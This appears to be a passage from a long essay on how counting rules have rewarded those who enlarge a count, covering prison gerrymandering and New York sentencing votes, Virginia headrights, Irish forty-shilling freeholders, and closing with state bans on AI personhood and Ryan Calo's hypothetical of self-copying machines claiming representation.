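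Payments for holding detainees attracted the counties, and those payments did not depend on the census. If the Census Bureau adopts its 2026 proposal on noncitizens, most detainees will not count toward apportionment, but counties will have the same financial reasons to hold them.

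## Whether legislators with prisons in their districts favoured more imprisonment

A town that won a prison gained inmates but rarely changed how many people the state imprisoned. State legislators could change that number because they wrote the sentencing laws, and they also influenced where prisons went. Critics charge that legislators with prisons in their districts defended long sentences to keep those prisons full, partly because inmates counted toward the districts' populations.

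### Choosing sites and setting sentences

Much of the evidence comes from New York, where legislators had a large say over prison sites. Thomas Coughlin, the state's corrections commissioner from 1979 to 1994, told *Newsweek* in 1990 that he gave the legislature a list and got one back the next day showing where the prisons would go. "They pick 'em," he said, according to Prison Legal News. Dale Volker, a Republican state senator from western New York, called himself "the keeper of the keys" because he controlled how new prisons were allocated. He said that legislators competed for them, according to a 2001 *New York Times* editorial reprinted in *Census count helps postpone drug reform in New York* (Wagner 2004).

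Some powerful state senators had many prisons in their districts. Hughes, in *Report takes state prisons to task*, counted prisons by district when the state had 71. Ronald Stafford, who chaired the Senate Finance Committee, had twelve; Volker, who chaired the committee on criminal law, had eight; and Michael Nozzolio, who chaired the committee on crime and corrections, had six. *To Be Equal Column 35*, a newspaper column, repeats a *Times* report that the town of Romulus got its prison largely because its senator chaired the corrections committee.

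The prison department had the usual reasons for building in the countryside, and a prison proposed for the South Bronx would have cost about three times as much per cell as a rural one. Mario Cuomo, a Democratic governor, started the building program, and legislators of both parties approved it.

A legislator gained much more from a new prison in his district than from longer sentences. The Romulus prison had 1,500 beds, all in Nozzolio's district. Longer sentences would have added inmates throughout the state, and after the 2000 census only about 5 percent of New York's prisoners were in the district that mapmakers proposed for him. Harsher laws would have had to add about 30,000 inmates to the state's prisons, an increase of more than 40 percent, to bring him another 1,500. Even then, the 1,500 would have made up only 0.5 percent of a Senate district. However, sentencing still affected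 prison construction, since the state would have had fewer new prisons to distribute if sentences had been shorter.

### Thorpe's study of three legislatures

In *Perverse Politics* (2015), the political scientist Rebecca Thorpe tested whether prisons affected legislators' votes on sentencing. She assembled records of the location and capacity of state, federal and private prisons in New York, California and Washington State between 2000 and 2010. She compared these with legislators' votes on punishments for nonviolent offenses, including drug-law reforms in New York in 2007 and 2008. Inlander's *Report finds rural prisons block sentencing reforms at the state level* (2015) also mentions votes on marijuana laws.

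Rural legislators might oppose shorter sentences even without a prison nearby, because rural areas tend to be conservative on crime. Thorpe therefore included a standard score for each legislator's ideology and compared members of the same party from similar rural areas. She used logistic regression, which estimates how each characteristic changes the odds of a particular vote. To show the size of the effect, she calculated the predicted vote for different numbers of prisons and population densities, holding all other variables at their averages.

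For a Democrat from rural New York, the predicted chance of opposing drug-law reform was about 40 percent if the district had no prisons and about 90 percent if it had the largest prison capacity. Thorpe gave these figures in an interview with Marema, in *The Politics of Prisons*. Republicans mostly opposed reform whatever district they represented, so prisons made less difference to their votes. The effect was weakest in Washington, which has few prisons.

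The 50-point difference is between two extremes, and there can't have been many New York Democrats with several prisons in their districts. According to the report Hughes describes, 93 percent of the state's inmates were in Senate districts that Republicans represented. The prediction for a Democrat with several prisons may therefore depend on a handful of legislators, mostly in the Assembly. Thorpe herself told Marema that it is very difficult to separate the effect of prisons from rural conservatism. An ideology score can't fully capture a legislator's views on crime, and a legislator who already favored long sentences might have worked harder to attract a prison.

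The study cannot separate the effect of prison jobs from that of the larger population count, because a bigger prison usually increases both. Thorpe (2015), in *How rural prison economies impede bipartisan efforts to end mass incarceration*, gives both as reasons for rural resistance to reform. But in Good Authority's *Republicans and Democrats support sentencing reform* (2015), she attributes the votes of Democrats who broke with their party to the importance of prison jobs.

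Thorpe's results for metropolitan districts suggest that jobs mattered more than population counts. She found no link between prisons and opposition to reform in those districts, although an inmate adds as much to an urban district's count as to a rural one's. If legislators had voted for long sentences mainly to keep their districts' populations up, those with urban prisons should have done so too. Thorpe attributes the difference to rural areas having fewer other industries and so depending more on prisons for work.

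State aid complicates the question further. Walker and Thorpe (2018), in *How changes to how the Census counts people has implications for democracy*, report that rural New York counties with large prison populations received state funding at a 46 percent higher rate than rural counties without prisoners. They excluded spending on the prisons and adjusted for what each county paid to the state. The inflated count may explain some of this gap, but a county represented by the chairman of the Finance Committee might have received more aid anyway.

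### New York's drug laws

Under the Rockefeller drug laws of 1973, judges had to give long sentences for drug crimes. Someone who sold two ounces of a narcotic faced at least 15 years in prison and possibly life. Drug offenders rose from 11 percent of new inmates in 1980 to 47 percent in 1998. All the prisons the state built from 1982 onward were upstate. The districts that gained them can't explain why New York passed the laws nine years earlier, but they could help explain why the state kept the laws for so long.

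Wagner (2002), in *Importing Constituents*, argued that counting prisoners upstate gave political weight to communities that benefited from prison jobs and took it from the communities that lost people to prison. He feared that this could start a cycle of prison growth. His analysis of the Senate map proposed that year found seven districts that would have been more than 5 percent below the average population of 306,072 if the mapmakers had left prisoners out:

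| Senator | Prisoners in the district | Below average as drawn | Below average without prisoners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stafford | 12,989 | 2.1% | 6.4% |
| Meier | 3,563 | 4.8% | 6.0% |
| Wright | 5,291 | 4.9% | 6.7% |
| Hoffman | 2,881 | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Seward | 3,108 | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Nozzolio | 3,551 | 4.8% | 6.0% |
| Volker | 8,951 | 3.9% | 6.8% |

Republicans controlled the Senate and had drawn upstate districts with smaller populations than those in Queens. In every district in the table except Stafford's, this reduced the number of actual residents more than counting inmates did. The Supreme Court had accepted a Texas map with a gap of 9.9 percent between the largest and smallest districts. New York's proposed gap was 9.78 percent, but it would have been at least 10.84 percent without the prisoners in Volker's district.

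Under a different count, the seven districts would have survived, but the mapmakers would have had to extend each one to take in a few thousand more people, which would have shifted the boundaries of other districts. Tilove (2002), in *Minority Prison Inmates Skew Local Populations as States Redistrict*, reports Wagner's estimate that counting prisoners at home could gain urban Democrats two seats in each chamber. Because the city's net loss of 43,740 residents to upstate prisons was only a seventh of a Senate district, the new boundaries would have had to change the result in several close districts to produce that gain.

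Changing the drug laws would have affected representation less than changing the count. According to Wagner's *Census’ transfer of incarcerated population creates legislative stalemate in New York* (2004), Volker's district held 2,391 drug offenders. If the state had freed them all before the census, the district would have been 4.6 percent below average, still within 5 percent. About 22,000 people were in the state's prisons for drug offenses, and roughly two-thirds of all state prisoners came from New York City. Releasing every drug offender would have returned about 14,500 people to the city, or a twentieth of a Senate district.

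Volker gave no sign in his published remarks that he opposed reform for the sake of the count. He told Tilove that it was a good thing inmates in his district could not vote, because "They would never vote for me." He also said that between the inmates and the cows in his home county, he would take his chances with the cows. He was joking about who would vote for him, though Wagner later described the remark as a choice between constituents. Volker did defend counting the inmates, arguing that the prisons were in his district and that the census had missed many people upstate.

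His remarks show that he did not think of inmates as voters he had to please, and other legislators also seem to have felt little connection to inmates held in their districts. The Brennan Center cites a survey in which 40 Indiana legislators compared a prisoner held in their district with no other ties to it and one from their district held elsewhere. All 40 considered the second more truly a constituent. A legislator who does not see inmates as constituents could still value them for adding to the district's population count, but the survey did not cover that.

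Volker also had reasons unrelated to the census for supporting the laws. He was a former police officer, and he told Tilove that he paid more attention to corrections workers than to inmates. His voters suffered little from the laws; in 2001 only three people from his home county went to state prison for drug offenses, according to Prison Policy Initiative's *Census counts of prisoners distort decision making on crime policy*. Stafford's spokesman told Hughes that the senator had welcomed prisons because his area was depressed and they provided "solid and steady employment." According to the *Times* editorial, senators and their aides denied that fear of losing prisoners influenced their support for mandatory sentences.

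In 2004 the Senate and Assembly appointed a joint committee to negotiate changes to the drug laws. Volker led the Senate's members, who included Nozzolio. Wagner reported that talks broke down on June 7 because the Assembly wanted to reduce a broad range of sentences and the Senate only the most extreme ones. Nozzolio had taken a similar position in *The Prison Explosion, Part 1c*, from a newspaper series. He supported modifying the laws but said that no more than 500 people were serving the longest terms, of 15 years to life. Shortening only those terms would have affected less than 1 percent of the state's inmates. A senator who wanted to keep prisons full would have preferred this narrow reform, but so would one who thought most drug sentences were about right.

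The census calendar makes the count an even less likely motive for the Senate's position in 2004. The districts adopted in 2002 were based on the April 2000 census and stayed in force through the election of 2010. If the state had released prisoners in 2004, the prisons would have needed fewer guards almost immediately, but Volker's district would have kept its boundaries and extra voting weight for four more elections.

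Democrats won control of the New York Senate in November 2008, under district lines that still counted prisoners upstate. In April 2009, before the state changed that count, the legislature passed a major reform of the drug laws that let judges send many offenders to treatment instead of prison. The count may have delayed reform, though, by making it easier for Republicans to hold the Senate in earlier years. Wagner made a similar point when he told Tilove that the three-fifths clause had kept the North from abolishing slavery long before the Civil War. This argument is about the power that a larger count gives, so it would hold even if no senator wanted more prisoners.

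### Resistance to closing prisons

New York's prison population began to fall about a decade before the state changed how it counted inmates. The New York Times' *A Growth Industry Cools As New York Prisons Thin* (2001) reported that officials expected a decline of about 9 percent, largely because crime had dropped in New York City. The corrections department froze hiring at 36 prisons and hoped to eliminate 614 jobs without layoffs. Criminologist Michael Jacobson predicted that towns would lobby against closing prisons as they had lobbied to open them.

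The people the newspaper interviewed in Cape Vincent, a town of 2,400 on the Canadian border, worried about jobs. The state wanted to cut 168 of the 528 jobs at the prison there, the town's second-largest employer after its public schools. One officer complained that changes to the drug laws would reduce the number of prisoners further. Others feared being transferred to prisons downstate. Again, none of this would immediately affect the count, because the census had recorded the prison's inmates sixteen months earlier.

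Several rural counties had taken a similar risk by building jails with extra room. They hoped to profit from the state, which paid counties to hold inmates when its own prisons were full. By 2001 they had empty beds, and the head of the state sheriffs' association said they were beginning to worry. The payments depended on how many prisoners the state sent, not on the census.

Resistance did not stop the closures. Brown (2012) noted that New York, California, Kansas and Michigan were closing prisons in 2011. By then, New York had decided to count inmates at their home addresses but had not yet held an election in the new districts. Brown also examined state laws passed in 2009 to reduce reliance on imprisonment. These laws were associated with state revenue, the share of corrections spending that came from federal funds, and the share of legislative seats that Republicans held.

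### What happened when states changed the count

In 2010 New York and Maryland passed the first laws requiring mapmakers to count prisoners at their home addresses. Under these laws, districts with prisons would no longer gain representation from future inmates, but prison jobs were unaffected. State aid should also have stayed much the same because, as Kajstura explains, ending prison gerrymandering changes political representation but not funding. Legislators' opposition to sentencing reform should therefore have weakened after 2010 if they had been defending long sentences to gain representation, but continued if they had been protecting jobs.

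Sixteen states had made this change by 2026. Williamson and King (2022), in *Redistricting and Incarceration*, list New York, Maryland, California, Colorado, Connecticut, Delaware, Illinois, Nevada, New Jersey, Virginia and Washington. Kajstura (2025), in *Fourteen states ripe for prison gerrymandering reform*, also names Maine, Montana and Pennsylvania. The other two are Minnesota and Rhode Island. The rules differ between states, and Illinois will first apply its law after the 2030 census. Kajstura hoped to persuade more states to act before that census.

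The fight over the New York law is good evidence that politicians valued the credit for prisoners already in their districts, but it does not show that they wanted more prisoners. Republicans opposed the change, and opponents challenged it in court after it passed, although the law did not threaten any prison jobs. A state court upheld it in 2011.

The parties had less at stake than they thought. Wood (2015) found in *One Significant Step*, a law review article, that Democrats gained no seats and Republicans lost none because of the New York and Maryland laws. Wood nevertheless argues that a legislator whose district needs inmates to reach its required population has "every incentive" to keep the prison full. But only inmates present on Census Day, once every ten years, count toward that population, and a mapmaker can make up for missing inmates by moving a boundary.

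Williamson and King studied 2,125 New York legislative races from 2002 to 2020. Inmates made up as much as 7 percent of a district's counted population when the state counted them where they were imprisoned, but no more than 1.35 percent once it counted them where they came from. Districts with more inmates in their count tended to vote Republican before 2010 and Democratic afterward. Williamson and King conclude that the new count altered elections across the state. However, the districts with many inmates in their count were mostly rural places with prisons before 2010 and mostly prisoners' home neighborhoods in cities afterward, so the reversal could reflect where prisoners come from more than any change in how people voted. Margins of victory grew, though Williamson and King had expected them to narrow, and the new count had no significant effect on the number of uncontested races.

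Their study covered elections, and nobody seems to have published a similar one on sentencing votes, prison populations or resistance to closures. National figures help only a little. The Sentencing Project's *One in Five* reports that the US prison population fell by 24 percent between 2009 and 2022. For most of that period, only New York and Maryland counted prisoners at their home addresses when drawing legislative districts. The old rule therefore did not prevent a large decline elsewhere, though imprisonment might have fallen faster without it.

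Prison districts have also not always matched what the charge would predict. Prison Policy Initiative's *What the ten worst prison gerrymanders of the 2020 redistricting cycle* reports that Democrats held six of the ten districts that prisons distorted most. More than 200 rural cities and counties, many of them conservative, have chosen to adjust the census figures for their own districts. Montana's reform had wide support in both parties. Many rural politicians were evidently willing to stop counting prisoners as local residents, perhaps because most had no prison in their own district and lost influence to those who did.

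### How a study could separate the count from the jobs

A better test would compare legislators' votes on sentencing, parole and prison closures before and after a state changed how it counted prisoners. It would need to include legislators with and without prisons in their districts, in both states that changed the rule and states that kept it.

Suppose that in the reform states, opposition to shorter sentences fell from 80 to 60 percent among legislators with prisons in their districts and from 50 to 40 percent among the rest. The drop would be 10 points larger in the prison group. If it were only 4 points larger in states with the old rule, the estimated effect of removing the credit would be 10 − 4 = 6 points. Subtracting the 4 points removes the effect of national trends that affected prison districts everywhere, such as falling crime or tighter budgets.

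The researcher would have to start the "after" period when the law passed, because from then on legislators knew that more inmates would not help them at the next redistricting. Ideally, the researcher would also follow the same legislators over time, since new maps change which voters they answer to.

When a prison's guards live in a neighbouring district, the inmates count in the district where the prison stands, but most of the wages may go to voters next door. If the count mattered more than the wages, the legislator with the prison should have opposed shorter sentences more firmly than the neighbouring legislator, at least until the counting rule changed. Federal prisons would be a useful check, because state sentencing laws do not determine how many people they hold. If state legislators with only federal prisons in their districts opposed shorter sentences as strongly as those with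 state prisons, they were probably not trying to keep those federal prisons full.

Even this design might not settle the question. The states that changed the rule were not a random sample, and some had begun reducing imprisonment before the change. Most legislatures also have few members with large prisons in their districts, so a small effect would be hard to detect. The states that first used home addresses after the 2020 census provide more cases, but their legislators have had only a few years to change how they vote.

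## When the reward went to the individual: Virginia headrights and Irish freeholders

A planter who bought people shared any extra House seat with his whole state, so he had less reason to buy them to gain one. Two other counting rules rewarded the person who enlarged the count. Colonial Virginia gave land to anyone who brought in a settler. In Ireland between 1793 and 1829, landlords could usually control the votes of tenants to whom they had granted the right kind of lease. If counting rules ever gave controllers a strong motive to enlarge the count, it is most likely to appear in these two cases.

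### Fifty acres for each person

The Virginia Company, which then ran the colony, adopted its rule on November 18, 1618. According to the Library of Virginia's *Headrights*, anyone who settled in Virginia or paid for another settler's passage could claim fifty acres for each person. Virginians used the word "headright" for both the claim and the person. The Crown kept the system after taking over the colony in 1624. Most servants came under indentures, contracts to work for several years in return for their passage, and whoever paid the passage got the land. The rule also covered enslaved Africans until about 1699.

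A planter who paid for twenty servants could therefore claim 1,000 acres. He did so in four steps:

1. He proved the arrivals to a county court, which gave him a certificate.
2. He took the certificate to the secretary of the colony, who issued the right to fifty acres for each name.
3. The county surveyor measured out a tract of that size.
4. He brought the survey and the right back to the capital and received a patent, the document that gave him title. It often listed the names of the people he had claimed for.

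A headright holder could also sell the right. According to Genfiles, a genealogy website, certificates apparently never expired, and a few holders waited decades to use them. A name in a patent therefore doesn't show when that person arrived, or that the new landowner had paid for the passage.

### Repeated and invented arrivals

Claimants soon found ways to get more land than the number of immigrants justified. A merchant and a ship's captain might both claim land for the same passenger. The planter who took him on sometimes claimed land for him too, as did the passenger himself when his term of service ended. If all four succeeded, they received 200 acres for one arrival. Some prominent merchants and officials claimed a new headright for themselves every time they returned from abroad.

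Other claims involved no arrival. People forged the names of immigrants, and clerks sold certificates to buyers who had brought nobody. One man added a zero to the 40 headrights in his patent, which would have turned 2,000 acres into 20,000. Officials tolerated these practices and sometimes profited from them.

By 1696 Edward Randolph, the surveyor general of customs in America, was reporting that huge grants to members of the governor's council had left no vacant land to take up. At fifty acres each, the 5 million acres cited in his report would correspond to 100,000 headrights, but so many claims were false that nobody could treat such a total as a count of immigrants. The Library of Virginia concludes that a system perhaps meant to create many small farms gave large tracts to a few merchants, shippers and speculators.

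### Whether the land brought the people

Writers on the headright system agree that it rewarded importation, but it is harder to say how much importation it caused. *Headright*, an encyclopedia article, says that the system contributed to the growth of indentured servitude and slavery, and that it gave families an incentive to travel together, since they received fifty acres for each member. But tobacco planters also wanted workers, so land was not their only reason to import servants.

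From 1699 Virginia sold rights to fifty acres for cash, according to Virginia Places' *The Land Companies of Colonial Virginia*. *John Blankenbaker's Germanna History Notes* gives the price as five shillings. A headright carried the same right to land, so buyers had no reason to pay more for one. If a servant's passage cost £6, or 120 shillings, the headright repaid about 4 percent of it. Planters paid the other 96 percent, so the servant's several years of labor must have been worth far more to them than the land right.

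Headrights may have been worth more in the early decades, when there were few other ways to get land. Even then, a planter who wanted only land could buy certificates and avoid feeding and housing servants. The reward may have mattered more to shippers, who made their money by carrying people. An extra fifty acres per passenger could have persuaded some of them to fill another berth or charge a little less.

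Virginia stopped granting land for enslaved Africans in 1699, yet planters bought many more Africans in the following decades than they had while each one could still bring fifty acres. This is only a rough test of the headright's effect, because Parliament had opened the African trade to more English merchants in 1698. But planters clearly did not need the land grant as a reason to buy people. The headright most clearly increased the number of claims, which grew faster than the number of immigrants because claimants could easily submit false names.

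### How a landlord made a voter

In Ireland the reward was political. An Irish freeholder was a man who owned land outright or leased it for his own life or the lives of other people named in the lease. nidirect's *About freeholders' records* explains that from 1727 only Protestants with a freehold worth at least forty shillings (£2) a year could vote. Catholics with such freeholds gained the vote in 1793 but still could not sit in Parliament. Voters had to declare their choice aloud until 1872, so a landlord knew how each tenant had voted and could evict those who disobeyed.

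Land let for a fixed number of years gave a landlord no votes. If he let it on a lease for lives, the tenant could swear that his holding was worth forty shillings a year, register, and vote. A landlord who split one farm among four tenants with such leases had four voters. The tenants often had little interest in registering. It cost about a shilling, and the prime minister, Wellington, said in *The Duke of Wellington's speeches on Catholic Emancipation (19)* that tenants would not pay even that. A landlord, a candidate or a political club paid it for them.

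Landlords gave up the chance to raise rents, which was worth more than the shilling. The historian W. A. Maguire writes in *Subdivision and Subletting of Holdings* that a typical eighteenth-century lease for three lives lasted half a century or more on average, and that the landlord could not raise the rent during that time. In a letter printed in the Ulster Historical Foundation's *Caledon lease*, a landowner who signed as M. Corke and Orrery advised the next holder of an Irish estate to let farms for 21 or at most 31 years. The landowner expected this to bring the best rents and lose only votes at county elections, which the writer thought the estate was better off without. Landlords who chose life leases to gain votes therefore gave up future rent for political influence, a trade that planters and prison towns rarely had to make.

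Wellington believed that soon after 1793 middlemen, tenants who rented large areas on long leases and sublet them in small pieces, began granting freeholds out of their own leases to gain influence. The great landowners then copied them.

A member of Parliament named Dawson described the resulting competition in a debate of May 1825, printed in Hansard's *HC Deb 09 May 1825 vol 13 cc454-80*. He said that small operators had turned their few acres into "a manufactory of freeholders," and that larger landlords had to create poor tenants too or lose their political standing. He claimed that nearly all of them wanted Parliament to stop the practice, but that none could safely stop alone. Unlike a planter who wanted more House seats for his state, an Irish landlord could not rely on his neighbors to add people, because every voter they created reduced the influence of his own voters.

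### Registrations in County Down

The House of Commons' *Accounts Relating to Freeholders* (1824) lists how many forty-shilling freeholders were registered each year in County Down, in the north of Ireland. Wellington told the Lords that a freeholder had to register twelve months before he could vote, so a landlord preparing for an election needed to act a year ahead.

| Years | Forty-shilling freeholders registered | General election the following year |
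|---|---|---|
| 1795 | 23 | No |
| 1796 | 8,199 | Yes |
| 1797–1800 | 357 | No |
| 1801 | 6,444 | Yes |
| 1802–1804 | 1,131 | No |
| 1805 | 3,781 | Yes |

Nothing in the record on slavery or prisons matches the calendar this closely. Some of the 8,199 men may already have had the vote and been entering their names in a new register, and some later registrations were probably renewals. But a tenant who wanted a secure lease for its own sake had no reason to register it just before an election. The pattern fades after 1805. Between 1,860 and 2,440 men registered each year from 1806 to 1809, and registrations peaked again at 3,625 in 1815, three years before the next general election. Elections could come at short notice, so landlords may have learned to keep their tenants registered.

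Forty-shilling freeholders soon greatly outnumbered all other registered voters. In County Cavan, they made up 7,110 of the 7,814 registered voters in 1826, according to *Registry of Freeholders in the County of Cavan*, which says landlords created these freeholds primarily, if not exclusively, for political power. Wellington reported 21,672 registrations in Mayo between 1822 and 1829, and 19,205 of those men could not write their names.

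The number of voters did not rise everywhere. In Wicklow it fell from about 3,000 in 1803 to about 1,500 in 1815, according to the Ulster Historical Foundation's *County Wicklow*. Earl Fitzwilliam's tenants made up about a third of the county's voters in 1795 and half by 1815. A landlord with that much influence in a shrinking electorate had little need to create more voters.

### Votes that existed only on paper

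Some of the new freeholds were fictitious, like Virginia's invented immigrants. A landlord could grant a tenant a freehold and immediately rent it back, which left the tenant with a vote and no land. The *Parliamentary Elections (Ireland) Act 1823* barred forty-shilling freeholders from using such arrangements to vote in the cities and towns that counted as counties, which suggests they were common enough to cause trouble. *Registered Freeholders Who Voted for Marshal Sir William Beresford*, published by Ireland Genealogy Projects, lists men who came to vote in County Waterford in 1812 and marks one as having "no freehold" and others as registered from a different estate.

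The registration deadline led to another trick. Wellington had heard that some landlords created many life leases, learned that the election would come too soon for the tenants to use them, and then converted the leases into outright ownership, at least on paper. A clause in a recent act, which he called "a bounty on fraud," made this possible by letting people register land without showing any title.

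Officials could also keep down a rival's count. In February 1826 a member of Parliament complained that magistrates in his county had stopped him from registering freeholders for twelve months, and that the election had passed in the meantime. He proposed taking that power away from them (Hansard, *HC Deb 07 February 1826 vol 14 cc127-8*). Virginia's officials had a similar advantage. Blankenbaker notes that anyone who wanted more than 400 acres needed special permission from the governor and council, and he suspects the real purpose was to limit competition. Alexander Spotswood, the lieutenant governor, easily got approval for a patent of 40,000 acres, enough for 800 headrights.

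### Whether the vote caused subdivision

By the early nineteenth century, much of Ireland was divided into farms too small to support a family securely. Some critics blamed the franchise. In the 1825 debate, Dominick Browne called the forty-shilling system one of the leading causes of Irish beggary and misery. The nationalist writer John Mitchel later wrote, in a chapter reproduced by Cartlann, that the low franchise had induced landlords to split up farms for political power.

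If they were right, the reward could have enlarged the population as well as the electorate, because more small farms would have let more young couples marry and stay on the land. Maguire accepts that some landowners encouraged subdivision to gain votes, but lists this as one of several causes. The population was already growing very fast, and high farm prices before 1815 increased demand for land. Tenants with long leases divided their farms among their children or sublet them for profit, and even a landlord with no interest in votes could not easily stop them.

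The timing supports Maguire, because landowners began to resist subdivision and combine small farms gradually after 1815, when prices had fallen but a forty-shilling lease still carried a vote. The County Down figures can't settle the dispute, because a landlord could make a voter by giving an existing tenant a new lease without dividing anything. The franchise almost certainly increased the number of voters. It probably encouraged subdivision on some estates, particularly where, as a judge named Day testified, a man "multiplies a mob of freeholders on a waste or moss" to gain importance in his county. But there is little evidence that it had much effect on Ireland's population.

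### How much control landlords had

A Virginia planter kept his fifty acres whatever the servant later did, but an Irish landlord benefited only if his tenants voted as he wished, and he needed this at every election. Many witnesses thought he could count on it. Daniel O'Connell, the lawyer who led the campaign to let Catholics sit in Parliament, testified that landlords often regarded the freeholders as part of "the live stock of the estate." Judge Day remembered a voter who, when asked to name his candidate, named Lady Kingston, probably his landlord. A Catholic bishop said that tenants registered under threat of eviction.

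The witnesses had reasons to exaggerate. In 1825 Parliament was considering a bargain that would admit Catholics and disfranchise the forty-shilling freeholders, and O'Connell had accepted disfranchisement to get Catholics admitted. Joseph Hume, a radical member who opposed disfranchisement, complained that the committee had asked witnesses whether they would object to it if Catholics were admitted in return. Captain O'Grady supported the bill but said he had seen contested elections in Ireland and never saw voters driven to the polls like cattle.

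Richard Martin, a member for County Galway, told a story to show that tenants could be independent. His colleague James Daly had promised to stay neutral in a contest between Martin and Daly's uncle. For every tenant of his who voted for one candidate, Daly would send two to vote for the other. Five tenants "broke loose," as Martin put it, and voted for him. Daly sent ten more to vote for his uncle, but all ten voted for Martin.

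Their loyalty did not help Martin. Fewer than forty people had come to their booth that day, so it was about to close, and the extra voters kept it open in a district where his opponent was strong. Martin thought this lost him 600 votes. Daly said instead that the five had come to vote for Daly, and that he had given Martin ten votes in return. Thomas Spring Rice, who supported the bill, told the House that this conversation was the best argument for it he had heard. Both men, after all, assumed that a landlord could hand over his tenants' votes. But on Martin's account, fifteen tenants had defied their landlord several years before anyone organized them to do so.

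Landlords' control also depended on the threat of eviction, which a very secure lease removed. According to the Ulster Historical Foundation's *County Antrim*, the fifth Earl of Antrim granted leases in perpetuity, and so large parts of his estate lost their political importance. His tenants could still vote, but he could no longer punish them for how they voted. A landlord who wanted votes had to give tenants enough security to qualify for the vote but keep them poor or indebted enough to obey.

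### Waterford and Clare

In 1823 O'Connell founded the Catholic Association, and the next year it began enrolling members for a penny a month. The local committees that collected the money could also run election campaigns. Broderick's *The Waterford County Election of 1826* describes how they campaigned against Lord George Beresford, whose family had held one of County Waterford's seats since the union with Britain in 1801. Beresford opposed letting Catholics into Parliament, while his challenger, the Protestant landowner Henry Villiers Stuart, supported it.

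Before the campaign Beresford appeared to have a majority of more than 600 votes, because landlords who supported him had so many tenants. Thomas Wyse, a local leader of the Association, proposed appealing to those tenants directly. O'Connell and the national leaders doubted this would work, since they too thought of the freeholders as their landlords' political property. But with help from the priests the appeal succeeded, and Stuart won by 1,357 votes to 527. Catholic freeholders also revolted that year in Louth, Monaghan, Westmeath and Cavan.

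The landlords retaliated. By September the Association had heard of 500 eviction notices on the Beresford estates. An official return of 1825 listed 2,199 forty-shilling freeholders in the county, so if each notice went to a different freeholder, the family was trying to evict more than a fifth of them. Supporters set up a fund for the victims, but the Association was still receiving appeals for help almost a year later.

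In 1828 O'Connell ran in a by-election in County Clare, although as a Catholic he could not take his seat. His opponent, William Vesey Fitzgerald, was on friendly terms with Catholics and had a good reputation as a landlord. The Peel Web reproduces figures of 2,057 votes for O'Connell and 982 for Fitzgerald. Fitzgerald wrote to Robert Peel, a leading member of the government, that he had won all the gentry and the fifty-pound freeholders. Fitzgerald therefore lost because of the small tenants whom landlords had registered in such numbers and whom O'Connell had recently compared to livestock.

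Opponents said that the tenants had only changed masters. Beresford's supporters accused priests of threatening Catholics with hell if they voted for him, and Wellington complained that political influence had passed from the landlords to the clergy. Priests certainly had influence, but a tenant who obeyed his priest risked losing his home, and thousands would probably not have taken that risk unless they cared about the result. Wellington also argued that uneducated voters were easier for priests to lead, yet by his own figures only 36 percent of the forty-shilling freeholders registered in Clare could not write their names, compared with 72 percent in adjacent Limerick.

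Landlords had created large numbers of voters on the assumption that they would stay obedient. Once an organization could reach those voters and offer them some protection, each extra freehold became a vote against the landlord who had created it, so the landlords who had registered the most tenants stood to lose the most.

### How the two rewards ended

Parliament admitted Catholics in 1829 and disfranchised the forty-shilling freeholders in the same session by raising the qualification in the Irish counties to £10 a year. The Lords approved the disfranchisement bill by 139 votes to 17 at its main debate. A speaker in *HC Deb 18 June 1832 vol 13 cc769-819* said there had been 216,000 county voters in name and about 200,000 in reality, and that the act left 25,000. Another estimate puts the number left at about 37,000, which would still mean a cut of more than 80 percent.

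The loss of control in Waterford and Clare was probably not the only reason for the act of 1829. Members had complained of perjury and sham freeholds for years, and in 1825, before either election, the Commons had voted 168 to 52 to go ahead with a similar bill. Unlike the act, that bill would have let existing voters keep the franchise. The act disfranchised the tenants and did nothing to the landlords who had made the false freeholds, a solution Hume had called unjust in 1825.

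Virginia had dealt with its own inflated count by selling land. Once anyone could buy the right to fifty acres for five shillings, people had little reason to invent immigrants. Virginians seldom used headrights in the eighteenth century, and in 1779 the legislature gave holders of old ones twelve months to claim their land or lose it. This did little harm to the people named in the patents, since most of them had never received the land.

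Irish tenants were in a worse position, because the vote had been one reason a landlord might want them on his estate. Mitchel believed that from 1829 British policy turned to removing what officials called the surplus population. Maguire, however, dates the change in landlords' behavior to the years after 1815, and the Great Famine of the 1840s ruined far more smallholders than any election law. Still, after 1829 a landlord who wanted to replace ten small tenants with one large farm would no longer lose nine votes by doing so.

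## Digital minds that might be counted

No government counts AI systems when dividing legislative seats, and none lets them vote. They are not legal persons under US law, and AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) reports that four states have passed laws that will stop judges from recognizing them as persons. Several lawyers and philosophers have warned that counting digital minds would give political power to whoever could create the most of them. Luther Martin made a similar charge about the slave trade in 1788. Adding a digital mind might take a few seconds and a spare computer, whereas adding a captive to a state's count in Martin's time took an ocean voyage.

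### State laws on AI personhood

Idaho passed the first ban on AI personhood in 2022, almost as an afterthought in a law that also denied personhood to animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) dates North Dakota's law to 2023 and Utah's to 2024. Tennessee followed in April 2026. The bill-tracking website FastDemocracy summarizes Tennessee's law as excluding AI, software, computer hardware and "any type of machine" from the word "person" in the state code. Legislators in eight other states have introduced similar bills, and Oklahoma's House passed one by 94 votes to 2.

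The sponsors have given various reasons. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) mentions candidates in Wyoming and abroad who tried to run AI systems for public office, which is a worry about who governs rather than who counts as a resident. A California law of September 2026 is closer to the problem of numbers because, according to Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), it makes clear that comments at local government meetings must come from real people and not from AI bots. Otherwise, a council that judged opinion by the number of comments would give the most influence to whoever ran the most bots.

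The Constitution divides US House seats among the states by "the whole number of persons in each State," so state bans can't settle who counts. If Congress or the federal courts decided that digital minds were persons in this sense, Tennessee would gain representation for minds that had no rights under its own law, as it did for enslaved people before the Civil War.

### Calo's dilemma

In 2015 Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, imagined a machine that says it has become self-aware, a claim nobody can disprove. The machine has read *Skinner v. Oklahoma*, a Supreme Court case that described having children as a basic civil right. It claims the right to copy itself, its only way to reproduce. The copies then argue that they should count toward representation in Congress, and eventually they ask for the vote.

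Calo thought that granting all of this would overwhelm the system of government. The Washington Times (2015) quoted him asking which of two rights people should take away, "the fundamental right to copy, or the deep, democratic right to participate." In The Boston Globe's *Robots Need Civil Rights Too* (2017), he asked what would happen if an AI could make 10 million versions of itself every second. At that speed, the copies would outnumber the US population in just over half a minute. He used this hypothetical to argue that the Constitution rests on the assumption that people have biological bodies and are born, grow old and die.

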